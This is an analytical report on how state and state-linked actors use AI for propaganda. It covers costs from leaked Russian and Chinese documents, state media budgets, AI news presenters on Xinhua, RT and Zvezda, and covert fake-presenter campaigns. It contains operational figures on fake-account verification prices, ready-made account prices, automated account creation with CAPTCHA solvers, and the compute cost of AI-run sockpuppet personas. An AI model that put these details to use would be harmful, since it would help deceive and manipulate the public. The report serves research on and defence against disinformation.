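Journalists at Delfi Estonia obtained several dozen newer files, including screenshots of chats between SDA staff and officials in Russia's presidential administration. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) identifies an official named Sofia Zakharova who oversaw the firm's funding. Some of the money presumably went on operations that AI cannot make cheaper. In September 2025, for example, six operatives travelled to Paris and left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres.

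*Projects 2026*, on Khodorkovsky's blog, translates one of the newer files, which sets monthly targets for 2026. A project called "AI News" was to publish 90 video clips a month in France, each adapted for six platforms, or 540 videos a month. If each clip lasted a minute and cost the $3.80 estimated earlier for avatar video, the 90 clips would cost about $340 a month. Paying separately for all 540 versions would cost about $2,050.

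Wages probably cost far more. In May 2026 the United Kingdom sanctioned 49 people who worked for the SDA, including writers, translators and video makers. At $5.47 an hour, the midpoint of Musser's range, 49 full-time employees would cost about $43,000 a month across all the firm's projects. Their jobs suggest that the SDA still employed people for work that software can now do, so it had either not yet made the savings in Musser's model or had kept its staff and raised its output.

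### Technology at GoLaxy and in Moldova

Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* describes a GoLaxy system that mines social media profiles and creates personas that adapt their messages to an audience. It also reports that the company had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents, which the researchers had not released.

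The researchers allege that GoLaxy used its personas before Taiwan's January 2024 election and list a DeepSeek reasoning model among its tools. DeepSeek released that model a year after the election, so any personas active at the time must have run on something else. The published descriptions give no budget, so the documents are evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build or sell but do not show whether it saved money.

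Operators of Russian campaigns in Moldova spent several million rubles a month on digital work and had more than thirty IT specialists, according to a leak described in Veridica's *The shadow factory of influence*. If "several" means three to nine, that is 100,000 to 300,000 rubles a month per specialist. Those are plausible salaries, so most of the technology budget may have gone to wages. Some of the software was used to manage people, such as a chatbot that gave hundreds of activists their assignments and collected their reports.

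### State media budgets

Overt state media have much larger budgets. Russia's draft budget for 2026 set aside 146.3 billion rubles for state television, other media and online propaganda projects, or about 12 billion a month, according to The New Times' *The Kremlin will increase spending on state propaganda to a new record* (2025). That is about $1.77 billion, according to Khomenko's *Putin Doubles Down on Propaganda With Record Spending in 2026 Budget*, and 7% more than in 2025. Ignoring inflation, Project Lakhta's 2017 spending would cover less than two days of this budget.

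Television gets most of the money. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia to cut defence spending in 2026 but sharply boost propaganda funding* (2025) cites an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, which put the 2026 allocation for state channels at 106.4 billion rubles, about 50% more than in 2025. The institute interpreted the increase as a return to traditional propaganda methods after attempts to adapt to social media. Spending would probably not be rising like this if cheap AI content were already replacing expensive broadcasting. However, channel budgets cover journalists, studios and transmission together, so these totals don't show how much is spent on content.

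Russia also spends heavily on distribution. VK, which runs a social network, a video platform and a messaging app, received 43.5 billion rubles from the federal budget in 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *VK Received $579M in Russian State Funds to Build YouTube Rival* (2026). That is equal to nearly a third of the roughly 137 billion rubles that state media received that year.

Estimates of Russia's spending on foreign audiences alone are less reliable. Kohanets reports in *Russia Boosts Foreign Propaganda Budget by 54% to Record $1.85 Billion* that Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, which has an obvious interest in the matter, puts it at $1.85 billion for 2026. That exceeds the whole state media allocation, including domestic channels, so the service must be counting other kinds of spending.

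### What fake accounts cost

Covert campaigns also need accounts. Most platforms text a code to each new user's phone, so anyone who opens accounts in bulk needs many phone numbers. Vendors receive these codes on banks of SIM cards and sell them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The researchers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and use four at a time to calculate the index.

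Verifying a fake account in the year to July 2025 cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring buyers to show photo ID.

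These national differences protect a country less than they seem to, because an operator can register a Facebook account in Russia and use it to discuss American politics. On WhatsApp and Telegram, however, users can see the country code of an account's phone number. Verification also costs more there, averaging $1.02 on WhatsApp and $0.89 on Telegram, compared with about $0.10 on X and Instagram. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, while prices on Facebook and Instagram showed no link to elections. The researchers suspect that demand from influence operations caused the increases. Scammers and ordinary political parties might also buy more accounts at election time, and the index does not identify buyers.

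The cost of a working account also depends on how often a vendor's phone numbers pass verification. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Platforms can often recognise cheap virtual numbers, whereas a physical SIM looks like an ordinary customer's. If a vendor charged the US average of $0.26 per attempt, a working account would cost $1.24 at the lower success rate and $0.29 at the higher one.

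Operators can also buy accounts ready-made. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, found Instagram and X accounts on sale for about 1 euro cent each in late 2025, and accounts on the Russian network VKontakte for about 72 cents. Five weeks after the researchers bought fake engagement, platforms had removed an average of 50% of the accounts that delivered it, up from 13% in 2024. The rate ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte, with X at 82%.

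Even at X's removal rate, an operator would spend only about €11 every five weeks to replace 820 of every 1,000 accounts. Losing an account that real people follow costs far more, because the operator has to win that audience again.

The NATO centre's team also spent €130 on advertisements launched from fake accounts and got 206,234 views, or €0.63 per thousand. Fake views on X cost only about €0.06 per thousand. If the advertising views came mostly from real people, and a euro is worth $1.15, getting more than about 5,000 views for a one-minute video would cost more than the $3.80 spent making it, and a million views would cost about $720. However, the team promoted only non-political posts, and platforms may check political advertising more strictly.

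These prices may not apply to governments. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says state operators often use their own infrastructure, though he suspects they outsource some of the work.

### Whether AI agents will make accounts cheaper to run

Opening an account costs cents, but making it pass for a person takes continual work. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that AI will take over this work too. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, and that coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write. By this definition, the agents also adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms. The paper argues that swarms could achieve their effects faster and at lower cost than human-run operations can, but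 it gives no cost estimate.

A simple calculation supports the computing part of the forecast. Suppose a persona writes ten replies a day, and the model reads 5,000 tokens of conversation before each one. At the prices of GPT-6 Luna, the small OpenAI model used in the earlier cost estimates, each persona would cost about 16 cents a month, or $160 for 1,000 personas. People paid $5.47 an hour to write 20 replies each hour would cost about $82,000 a month for the same output. The difference would easily cover phone numbers, proxy servers and some supervision.

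Suppose running accounts takes up 30% of a campaign's budget and content another 20%. Cutting content costs by 75% would make the campaign 15% cheaper. If AI agents took over running the accounts and cut that cost by 75% too, the campaign would be 37.5% cheaper.

In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Using small open-weight models to run personas in real coordinated campaigns also remained untested. The paper, which has the same lead author as the original forecast, predicts that hybrid operations will come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms.

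Investigators have found simpler automation. According to onepercentrule, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab uncovered more than 3,600 Telegram bots that had posted over 316,000 comments, about 88 each, in channels for occupied parts of Ukraine. The bots used language models to vary the wording. This is good evidence that AI writes for automated accounts, but weak evidence that agents plan, coordinate or build relationships without people.

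AI is also not needed for every task. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues opened accounts automatically on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram by linking ordinary email and text-message services, with some help from paid CAPTCHA solvers on X and Instagram. Facebook and Bluesky suspended their automated accounts at once. If the SDA's comment totals are even roughly right, one bot operator and eight commentators were already producing a huge number of posts in early 2024, which leaves little labour for AI agents to replace.

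The SDA's plans for 2026 look conventional in this respect. The firm had chosen an outside contractor to monitor 10,000 accounts and post 2,000 messages a month in discussions around opinion leaders. A person writing 20 messages an hour would need 100 hours a month, which would cost about $550 at Musser's midpoint wage, so AI could save very little on the writing. AI agents could save more by choosing which conversations to join and keeping up relationships afterwards, if they can do it well enough that real people keep replying.

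## State broadcasters that use artificial presenters openly

State broadcasters already have channels and viewers, so they avoid most of the spending on accounts and paid articles that takes up much of a covert campaign's budget. An artificial presenter can save them wages or let them make programmes they would not otherwise have made. Broadcasters often promise both benefits when they introduce an artificial presenter, but they rarely publish figures for either.

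### Xinhua and Chinese television

Xinhua introduced what it called the world's first AI news anchor on 8 November 2018, at the World Internet Conference in eastern China. The search company Sogou supplied the technology. According to Xinhua's *World's first AI news anchor makes "his" China debut* (2018), the presenter could work 24 hours a day on the agency's website and social media accounts, reducing production costs and improving efficiency.

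Xinhua was open about using artificial presenters. One avatar was the double of its newsreader Qiu Hao, and its script included the claim that it could be "endlessly copied", as The Guardian's *China unveils world's first AI news anchor* (2018) reported. An English-speaking avatar resembled another newsreader. Editors typed in the news and the avatars read it out on Xinhua's app, its WeChat and Weibo accounts and its television webpage, according to CGTN's *China's Xinhua news agency debuts world's first AI anchors*.

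The saving came mainly from production. Makers of virtual characters used to create the pictures first and add the voice afterwards, whereas Sogou's software produced both together from a text. Wang Yanfeng, manager of the company's voice division, told China Daily (2018) that this would greatly reduce post-production costs. Salaries probably mattered less, because celebrity newsreaders at Chinese state stations earn relatively little from their employers and often make extra money from endorsements and books, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xinhua News Agency debuts AI anchors in partnership with search engine Sogou*. A Sogou representative told Sixth Tone that the avatars would assist human reporters, not replace them.

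The avatar presented 3,400 reports in 2018, totalling more than 10,000 minutes, according to NewscastStudio's *Chinese network upgrades 'robot anchor' with movement, gestures* (2019). If all of them followed the November debut, Xinhua published about 63 a day, each roughly three minutes long. A conventional team that finished 30 minutes of news a day, as in the earlier cost estimate, would have needed 333 working days to produce the same total, so Xinhua would have needed six teams working every day until the new year. The agency seems unlikely to have hired them, so it probably would not have made most of these videos without the avatar. How many people watched them is unknown.

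In 2019 Xinhua updated the avatar so it could stand and gesture. A later 3D version could walk around during a broadcast and needed only text as input, according to Speech Technology's *Chinese Firm Sogou Introduces 3D AI News Anchor*. But by 2023 few Chinese outlets were using artificial presenters continuously, and those that did mostly used them for short bulletins on apps.

In 2021 China's broadcasting regulator published a plan to modernise production and cut costs with AI and other technology. The national broadcaster CCTV and stations in Zhejiang, Hunan and Shanghai have launched artificial presenters, some doubles of well-known hosts, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Next-Gen TV Anchors Hustle for a Job AI Is Already Doing*.

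The most ambitious case was in Hangzhou, where six avatars presented the city's main news programme for eight nights over Chinese New Year in 2025 so that the human newsreaders could go home for the holiday. One avatar, Xiaoyu, was the double of the presenter Liu Yuchen, who told Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Hangzhou news program adds AI-generated hosts*, that first seeing it was "magical". Liu also mentioned more than a year of "continuous learning", which suggests that making a convincing double of a particular person took the station much more work than a stock avatar would have.

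On 4 May 2026, Hunan Economic Television introduced two avatars, Sheng Sheng and Shuang Shuang, with the on-screen label "AI generated". Many viewers thought this meant that AI had also produced the news, and they complained. Two days later the station changed the label to explain that only the images were artificial, and it said that people still did all the reporting, writing and editing.

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism, pointed out that the station did not mention that its parent company is wholly controlled by the provincial Communist Party's propaganda office. The new label was accurate about the technology but did not help viewers judge the independence of the reporting. Such labels generally have this weakness as a defence against propaganda, because the control that matters is usually over the script.

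### RT's claim

RT, Russia's state-funded international broadcaster, claims the most extensive use of artificial presenters of any channel. In October 2024 its editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, told the Moscow channel TV Centre that a "significant proportion" of RT's presenters did not exist. She said RT had generated their faces, voices and characters, and that they had their own social media accounts. Simonyan also said RT no longer used picture editors because AI chose or created the images, according to Techdirt's *Editor-In-Chief Of RT, Russia's Main Propaganda Network*.

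Simonyan gave more reasons in an interview with the newspaper *Vedomosti* on 14 November, translated in Meduza's *At the Margaritas of madness* (2024). She said that using artificial presenters was "much cheaper than hiring a real person" and let RT launch many more projects. They needed no salary, insurance or encouragement, she said, they would not ring their boss in tears in the middle of the night, and the police could not arrest them or search their homes. This last advantage may matter a good deal to a channel banned in many Western countries.

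RT first used Western AI models and developed more of its own after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Simonyan said RT's IT staff had found this easy. Western AI companies cannot monitor RT's use of its in-house models or refuse its requests.

Outsiders have confirmed very little of this. Simonyan did not say how many presenters were artificial, which programmes they appeared in or how much money they saved. Press coverage has named at least one. According to Ground News' *Russian RT Channel Harnesses Artificial Intelligence in a Frightening New Way*, the Finnish newspaper *Ilta-Sanomat* mentioned the Spanish-speaking Anastasia. A single named example makes the practice believable but does not show that there are many artificial presenters.

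In a conference paper on neural networks in television, Averchenkova (2025), a student in Moscow, lists lower costs and faster production among the benefits that RT gets from AI. The paper's only sources on RT's practice are Simonyan's *Vedomosti* interview and RT's own material, so it is not independent evidence of them. But Averchenkova adds that artificial presenters work poorly for live and breaking news.

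Simonyan had reasons to exaggerate, because the claim makes RT look modern and hard to silence. Techdirt warned that the claim might itself be propaganda. But artificial presenters are not technically difficult to produce. Commercial services sell them for a few dollars a minute, and a channel that broadcasts in several languages has more use for them than most. RT very probably has some artificial presenters, but the size of their role is unknown.

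The saving may also be smaller than "much cheaper" suggests. If presenters' pay makes up 5% of a channel's costs, replacing half the presenters with free software would save only 2.5%. Dropping the picture editors might save at least as much. Russia's state media budget is still growing despite any savings, which would fit Simonyan's remark about new projects if RT spent its savings on them.

It is also unclear how openly RT uses these presenters. "We don't keep this a secret," Simonyan said, but a viewer in Mexico is unlikely to read interviews in *Vedomosti*, and telling a newspaper does not replace an on-screen notice. She took pride in how hard RT's other AI projects were to recognise, including a film in which Stalin would give interviews and about 100 of Vladimir Putin's speeches in English in his own voice. Asked whether Putin had approved the speeches, she said she had not briefed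 him.

Another Russian state outlet, the news agency Sputnik, launched the "Dugin Digital Edition" in 2025. In it, an AI version of the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin comments on the day's news in English, according to 404 Media's *Russian State TV Launches AI-Generated News Satire Show*. The programme's name makes the use of AI fairly clear. The programme seems to add an English-language commentator without replacing anyone, since Dugin can still appear in person.

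### PolitUkladchik

In August 2025 Zvezda, a national channel owned by Russia's defence ministry, began *PolitUkladchik* (roughly "the political packer"), a programme that runs for about 40 minutes on Friday evenings. The host, "Natasha", looks and sounds like Natalia Metlina, a Zvezda presenter who also sits in the Russian parliament for Putin's party. The script describes Natasha as created entirely by a neural network, and thanks Metlina for the voice and "feminine charm". Natasha's declared task is to collect the West's political nonsense of the past week and pack it into viewers' heads like sweets in a box.

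Much of the programme consists of fabricated scenes with Western leaders. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, sings a Soviet song. Emmanuel Macron, in a pink tutu, helps Volodymyr Zelensky get dressed. An artificial Boris Johnson, speaking Russian with a thick English accent, says that Britain "fertilizes" world politics, and an artificial Donald Trump proposes to end the war by building a casino with golden toilets in Moscow.

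Zvezda advertised *PolitUkladchik* as the world's first television programme created by AI, and said the AI chose, analysed and commented on the news by itself. The advertisement joked that the editors might disagree with the AI but usually did not. Nobody outside the channel has established how much of this is true. Kalev Leetaru, who found the programme while cataloguing Russian broadcasts, wrote in the GDELT Project's *How AI-Powered Story Cataloging Stumbled Upon The "World's First Television Program"* that the extent of the AI's editorial role was unknown.

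Accounts differ on whether the host is human. The GDELT Project described a human presenter reading an AI's choices to the camera, while Worldcrunch described the whole show as AI-generated. Leetaru told 404 Media that a viewer who didn't know about the AI would never guess it was involved and would see a traditional Russian propaganda show. Metlina, or someone else, may therefore be playing an AI presenter in at least part of the programme.

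Maxime Audinet, a researcher at the French military institute Irsem, sees an economic logic in such programmes because AI makes information and disinformation cheaper to produce and spread. At the $3.80 to $11.40 a minute estimated earlier for avatar video, 40 minutes would cost about $150 to $460. The real figure must be higher because comic scenes with several characters take more work than a newsreader at a desk. Zvezda already has studios and presenters, so the main attraction is probably the lifelike versions of Trump and Macron rather than the savings. An older satirical show would have used impersonators or puppets.

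### Can satire that declares its use of AI deceive?

*PolitUkladchik* probably deceives few people by the usual standard for a deepfake, which is whether they take it for a genuine recording. Viewers learn from Natasha's introduction that the host is artificial, and few will believe that Macron wore a tutu to dress Zelensky. But Worldcrunch found nothing on the screen to show that the host was virtual, so anyone who tunes in late or sees a short clip online may not realize it.

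The claims that accompany the jokes are a more serious problem. In one episode the host reported that Macron had admitted, in a private conversation with the economist Jeffrey Sachs at the Élysée Palace, that NATO was responsible for the war in Ukraine. An artificial Macron then defended the remark as a clever chess move in an obviously comic interview. A viewer can recognise the interview as fake and still believe that the real Macron made the admission. The sketch encourages this belief because the joke only works if the admission was real.

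The announcement that AI chose the stories could also mislead people. It suggests that a machine with no stake in the war made the selection, when the channel belongs to a ministry that is fighting it. Hunan's station had the opposite worry and insisted that people did the editing. If Zvezda's editors also pick the topics, its AI disclosure is deceptive.

RT's twentieth-anniversary campaign in 2025 used AI versions of American news presenters, including Sean Hannity of Fox News, who appears to ask why he supports every "illegal war" the United States has started this century. Karnib's *RT marks 20 years with AI-generated campaign questioning global media narratives* reports that RT's deputy editor-in-chief, Anna Belkina, linked the campaign to the channel's motto, "Question More". The campaign seems to be aimed at the Middle East, Africa, South America and South-East Asia, according to *20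 Years of RT* by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with its own interest in the subject. Viewers there, unlike Americans who know Hannity, may not be familiar enough with his opinions to recognise the question as satire.

Nobody has tested what viewers of either production came to believe. The most likely harm is that viewers remember a false or doubtful claim from an obviously artificial scene, which an "AI" label would do little to prevent.

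### Public channels and journalists in danger

Other broadcasters use the same technology for purposes that have little to do with propaganda. TVM, Malta's public channel, had an avatar of Alexiei Dingli, a professor of artificial intelligence, present a series on the subject. The avatar introduced itself as an avatar in the first episode, according to Gazzetta di Malta's *TVM unveils AI television presenter*. *First ever non-human news presenter sparks eerie debate* (Ingle, 2025) reports that Britain's Channel 4 used an artificial presenter in its documentary series *Dispatches* in October 2025 to show the dangers of replacing people with AI.

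Asharq News, a Saudi-based Arabic channel, introduced an AI double of its presenter Hadil Eleyan on 11 March 2024. Eleyan talked to the avatar on air, and it presented a segment in languages including Russian, Spanish and Mandarin. The channel's director of creative services said that AI should make people more productive, not replace them, according to Arab News' *Asharq News debuts AI anchor on air* (2024).

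The newest case is Talia, Lebanon's first AI-generated presenter, which appeared on Télé Liban around the start of November 2026. Jucan (2026) reports in *O prezentatoare TV generată de inteligența artificială stârnește controverse la postul public* that it caused controversy within days. Télé Liban is the country's only public channel, and years of national crisis have left it struggling. Its director, Elissar Naddaf, has planned a new schedule and international partnerships, according to L'Orient Today's *Elissar Naddaf, the first woman to head Tele-Liban, brings fresh momentum*. A struggling station has an obvious interest in cheap programming, but this doesn't establish why Télé Liban created Talia.

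Journalists in Venezuela have used artificial presenters to protect themselves from the government. President Nicolás Maduro's re-election in July 2024, which rights groups called fraudulent, led to a further crackdown on the press. In August, journalists working with the Latin American organisation Connectas launched Operación Retuit, a series of 15 short videos about the country's political situation. Two avatars, La Chama and El Pana, presented the news so that no reporter had to show their face, according to Newswav's *These hyper-realistic AI generated news anchors are fooling the internet* (2025). GZERO Media's *Meet Venezuela's new AI broadcasters* translates the names, which are Venezuelan slang, as "the girl" and "the friend".

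Simonyan and the Venezuelan journalists thus both valued a presenter whom the police cannot arrest. The journalists told viewers that the faces were artificial and, understandably, kept the reporters' names secret. Because of that secrecy, viewers cannot check who did the reporting and have to rely on Connectas's reputation and the evidence in the videos.

### Audiences and jobs

Few audience figures exist, and most are for clips on social media. The table lists the main cases and what has been reported about the effect on staff.

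| Presenter | First shown | How viewers could know | Known audience | Effect on staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua's double of Qiu Hao | November 2018 | Announced at launch and in its script | None | Probably extra output |
| Six avatars in Hangzhou | New Year holiday, 2025 | Publicised as AI | Millions of views on social media | Holiday cover |
| Sheng Sheng and Shuang Shuang, Hunan | May 2026 | Label on screen | None | Reporters and editors stayed; effect on newsreaders unclear |
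| RT's artificial presenters | By October 2024 | Simonyan's interviews; on-screen notice unclear | None | Fewer picture editors and more projects, by RT's account |
| Natasha, Zvezda | August 2025 | Spoken introduction | None | New programme |
| Hadil Eleyan's double, Asharq News | March 2024 | Appeared beside the real presenter | Over 1 million views of one clip | Extra languages |
| Talia, Télé Liban | Autumn 2026 | Known publicly as AI | None | Unclear |
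| La Chama and El Pana, Venezuela | August 2024 | Presented as AI | None | Protected working reporters |

The figures for Hangzhou and Asharq News come from the avatars' debuts, when the technology itself was news. They show that people were curious about an artificial presenter, but they are weak evidence that anyone would watch one every evening. In 2024, *The Garden Island*, a newspaper in Hawaii, worked with an Israeli company on a YouTube news show with AI presenters. According to 404 Media, each episode drew fewer than 1,000 viewers, the reactions were overwhelmingly negative, and the paper ended the show after a few months. A small local paper's experience is a poor guide to national television, though.

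People who see a programme on Zvezda or CCTV would have been watching anyway, so the presenter accounts for little of the audience. Comparing the same bulletin's ratings before and after it switched to an avatar would show whether the avatar attracts or repels viewers, but no such comparison is available for any of these channels.

Some stations have replaced staff with AI presenters, or planned to. A Polish radio station caused a public row in October 2024 when it dismissed its journalists and relaunched with AI presenters, according to Newswav. Han Rubing, a 26-year-old newsreader in northern China, at first saw the Hangzhou avatars as a novelty that had put nobody out of work. A few weeks later, a programme at Han's station announced plans to replace its human host with an AI model. Han told Sixth Tone that avatars were still stiff in live interviews. Han was training to conduct such interviews,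 reasoning that newsreaders who only read scripts are the easiest to replace.

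## Covert state-linked networks that use fake presenters

Unlike RT or Zvezda, covert operators have to hide who is behind their presenters, and they usually start with no viewers. Networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), a paper from the Helsinki research centre Hybrid CoE. Investigators have since tied fake presenters to China, Russia and Iran, though in some cases they could establish only which government the presenter supported.

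### Wolf News

In late 2022, accounts in the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage began promoting two videos from an outlet called Wolf News on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Graphika was already monitoring the network, which it had exposed several times since 2019. The presenters attacked the US government's record on gun violence in one video and argued in the other that the world economy needed China and the United States to cooperate. None of the posts got more than 300 views, according to Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*. The firm had never seen a state-aligned operation use video of people who did not exist.

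The faces helped identify the supplier, though they played no part in the discovery. A reverse image search found the same man and woman in advertisements in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish. In one, for a freight broker, the man introduced himself as Mr. Cruise and said he was an avatar. Synthesia's website listed the pair as "Jason" and "Anna". Stock avatars are cheap because many customers share them, but this also means anyone can trace them. An operator who generated a new face would avoid this problem.

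Graphika was more cautious about who had ordered the videos than about whose software had made them. It called the operators pro-Chinese without naming any part of the Chinese government.

According to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*, Synthesia did not allow political content but had only four people checking for violations. Propaganda delivered in a calm voice is also harder to spot than hate speech. The company banned the customers responsible, but they lost very little because a basic subscription cost $30 a month.

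Graphika thought the main benefit to the operators was fast, cheap production. The scripts were full of grammatical errors, and the operators relied on fake accounts to promote the videos. A current language model would correct the grammar but would not give the accounts any followers.

### Burkina Faso and Venezuela

Within weeks, other people had used the same service to make videos urging the people of Burkina Faso to support Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who had taken power in the country's second coup within a year. In one, an avatar introduced herself as Alisha, a Pan-Africanist, and appealed to the solidarity of the Burkinabe people. VICE World News confirmed that the avatar came from Synthesia, which banned the customer but refused to name them. Graphika attributed the videos to "unidentified actors", so the case is state-linked only in the weak sense that the videos supported a government.

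The videos apparently spread through WhatsApp, where outsiders cannot count views. One circulated widely on Twitter after Lauren Blanchard, an Africa specialist at the US Congressional Research Service, shared it there without knowing who had made it. Her post may well have brought the video more viewers outside Burkina Faso than its makers did.

The link to the state is stronger in Venezuela. In early 2023 a YouTube channel called House of News en Español published videos in which Noah and Daren, two more avatars from Synthesia's catalogue, spoke American English and praised the country's economy and tourism. One clip was titled "Venezuela and its economy, myth or reality?", according to Vice. The state television channel VTV then broadcast a House of News item about the money a baseball tournament had supposedly made, although no official figures existed. The Star's *Venezuela, China, Biden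 and extraterrestrials* (2023) reported that a VTV presenter, Barry Cartaya, claimed people in the United States and much of Latin America were talking about the numbers.

Much of the avatars' value to VTV came from their accents. Noah sounded like a foreign journalist who had examined the economy and been impressed, whereas a Venezuelan newsreader praising it would have sounded like the government. This worked as long as viewers believed Noah was American, even if they did not know or like him.

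Misbar's *The Dark Side of AI Propaganda in Venezuela* (2023) reports that the videos had nearly 716,000 views and treats VTV as their maker. VTV broadcast the videos, but that does not establish who produced them. Nicolás Maduro, then president, rejected the accusation. He said the videos were "popular intelligence", not artificial intelligence, and did an impression of a robot.

Synthesia banned the account and the videos disappeared from YouTube, but exposure did not deter the government from using artificial presenters. A few weeks later Maduro introduced "Sira", an avatar that appeared frequently on his programme, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* (2023). Sira was openly artificial, so journalists had no deception about the presenter's identity to expose.

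### The hacked television streams in the Emirates

On the evening of 10 December 2023, hackers interrupted European channels that people in the United Arab Emirates were watching through unlicensed set-top boxes. The screens froze, and the hackers displayed a message saying they had "no choice" but to deliver their message this way. An AI newsreader then presented a bulletin about Palestinian women and children, with graphic footage and a running count of the dead and wounded. One Dubai resident had been watching BBC News, and another viewer, who had children in the room, tried other channels and found the same bulletin on all of them, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE* (2023).

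Of all these cases, this one has the firmest attribution. In February 2024, Microsoft assessed in *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas* (2024) that Cotton Sandstorm, a group run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had carried out the attack under the name For Humanity. It said this was the first time it had seen Iranian operators make AI a key part of their messaging. In October, the US authorities and Israel's cyber directorate stated the same conclusion without qualification in the FBI's *New Tradecraft of Iranian Cyber Group Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan aka Emennet Pasargad* (2024), which draws on the FBI's own investigation. Israel is not neutral about Iran, but Microsoft had reached its judgement months earlier.

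The hackers broke into three streaming services and posted videos of the operation on Telegram themselves. Viewers and news outlets in the Emirates, Britain and Canada reported disruptions that matched the hackers' claims. This corroboration matters because Iranian groups often exaggerate their attacks. Microsoft found that footage one group claimed to have filmed at an Israeli air base came from a town with a street of the same name.

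No audience figure exists, partly because the boxes were illegal and their owners had little reason to come forward. The operators did reach real viewers, by breaking into a service people were already watching. Using an avatar meant they didn't have to find someone willing to present the bulletin, though a masked activist or a plain voiceover could have filled the same few minutes. The hack and the footage probably made most of the impression on viewers.

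### Taiwan's election

Spamouflage kept using artificial presenters after Synthesia's ban. Microsoft tracks the network as Storm-1376 and links it to the Chinese Communist Party. Its report *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) found that the network was making more of these videos by the winter of 2023–24 than before. The operators used CapCut, a video editor from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The cost model predicts such a switch when a close substitute exists.

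Taipei Times (2024) reported that before Taiwan's election on 13 January 2024, one of these presenters made unfounded claims about the private life of the ruling party's candidate, William Lai, including that he had fathered illegitimate children. The same artificial face also appeared in Mandarin and English videos that blamed the United States and India for unrest in Myanmar. Reusing the face saved effort, but it also made it easy for investigators to connect the two campaigns.

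Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) calls this the first time the company had seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election, and sums up the result in the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)". The evidence is much better for the surge than for the failure. Microsoft could list and date the items, but it published no view counts for the presenters and no measure of what voters believed. Lai's win is consistent with the videos having either no effect or a small one.

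### Operation Overload

Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign also known as Matryoshka and Storm-1679, has run since 2023. Its operators usually put the logos of real broadcasters on their own videos and pose as those broadcasters' journalists, rather than inventing a news channel. The Finnish company CheckFirst calls the campaign Kremlin-linked and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research group, calls it Russian-aligned, but neither phrase identifies an agency or contractor.

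This campaign comes closest to allowing a comparison of one operation before and after it adopted AI tools. CheckFirst and Reset Tech, a London non-profit, found 230 separate items from July 2023 to June 2024, and 587 from September 2024 to May 2025. Monthly output more than tripled, from about 19 items to between 65 and 73, depending on whether the second period counts as nine months or eight. Gilbert reports in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* that AI helped to make most of the later items and that the tools were ordinary consumer products. The researchers identified one of them as Flux AI, an image generator.

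AI probably caused much of this increase, but the count does not show how much. The operators may also have hired more people, and Germany held a federal election during the second period. The researchers were on their third report by then and presumably had a better idea of where to look.

Video's share of the items barely changed, from about 65% in the first period (150 of 230) to 63% in the second (367 of 587). It should have grown if AI had made video much cheaper relative to other formats. The operators seem instead to have used the tools to tell each story in more formats, which the researchers call "content amalgamation".

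Operation Overload posted almost entirely in English on X in the second quarter of 2025, although AI had made translation into other languages cheap. English posts made up 96% of the campaign's output on the platform, up from 69% in the first quarter, according to ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025). ISD thinks the operators wanted to simplify production and speed it up.

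The campaign's operators email newsrooms and fact-checkers links to their own fakes and ask whether they are genuine. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, the first report on the campaign, found that the operators had approached more than 800 organisations by email or on social media. They apparently want to waste fact-checkers' time and to get a real news outlet to show the fake, even with the word "FAKE" across it.

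Gilbert reports that the campaign sent up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients from September 2024. CheckFirst recorded just over 700 emails in that period. The difference would make sense if the researchers multiplied 700 messages by 240 addresses, which gives 168,000. The larger figure would then be an upper limit that assumes every message went to every address. Even so, a single fact-checker could have received about 700 requests in eight or nine months, or two to three a day. The researchers found that AI had not written the emails, so the campaign's most distinctive method of distribution made little use of AI.

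Estimates of the campaign's reach vary. In May 2025 the researchers found 13 TikTok accounts whose videos had received 3 million views before TikTok demoted them. An average of about 230,000 views per account would be remarkable for accounts a few weeks old. ISD examined more than 60 TikTok accounts from the same campaign and doubts that these views came from real viewers. Some accounts had more likes than views, in one case nearly ten times as many, and ISD believes bots produced most or all of the reactions on TikTok and X. On Bluesky, where ISD found no bots, posts averaged less than one like.

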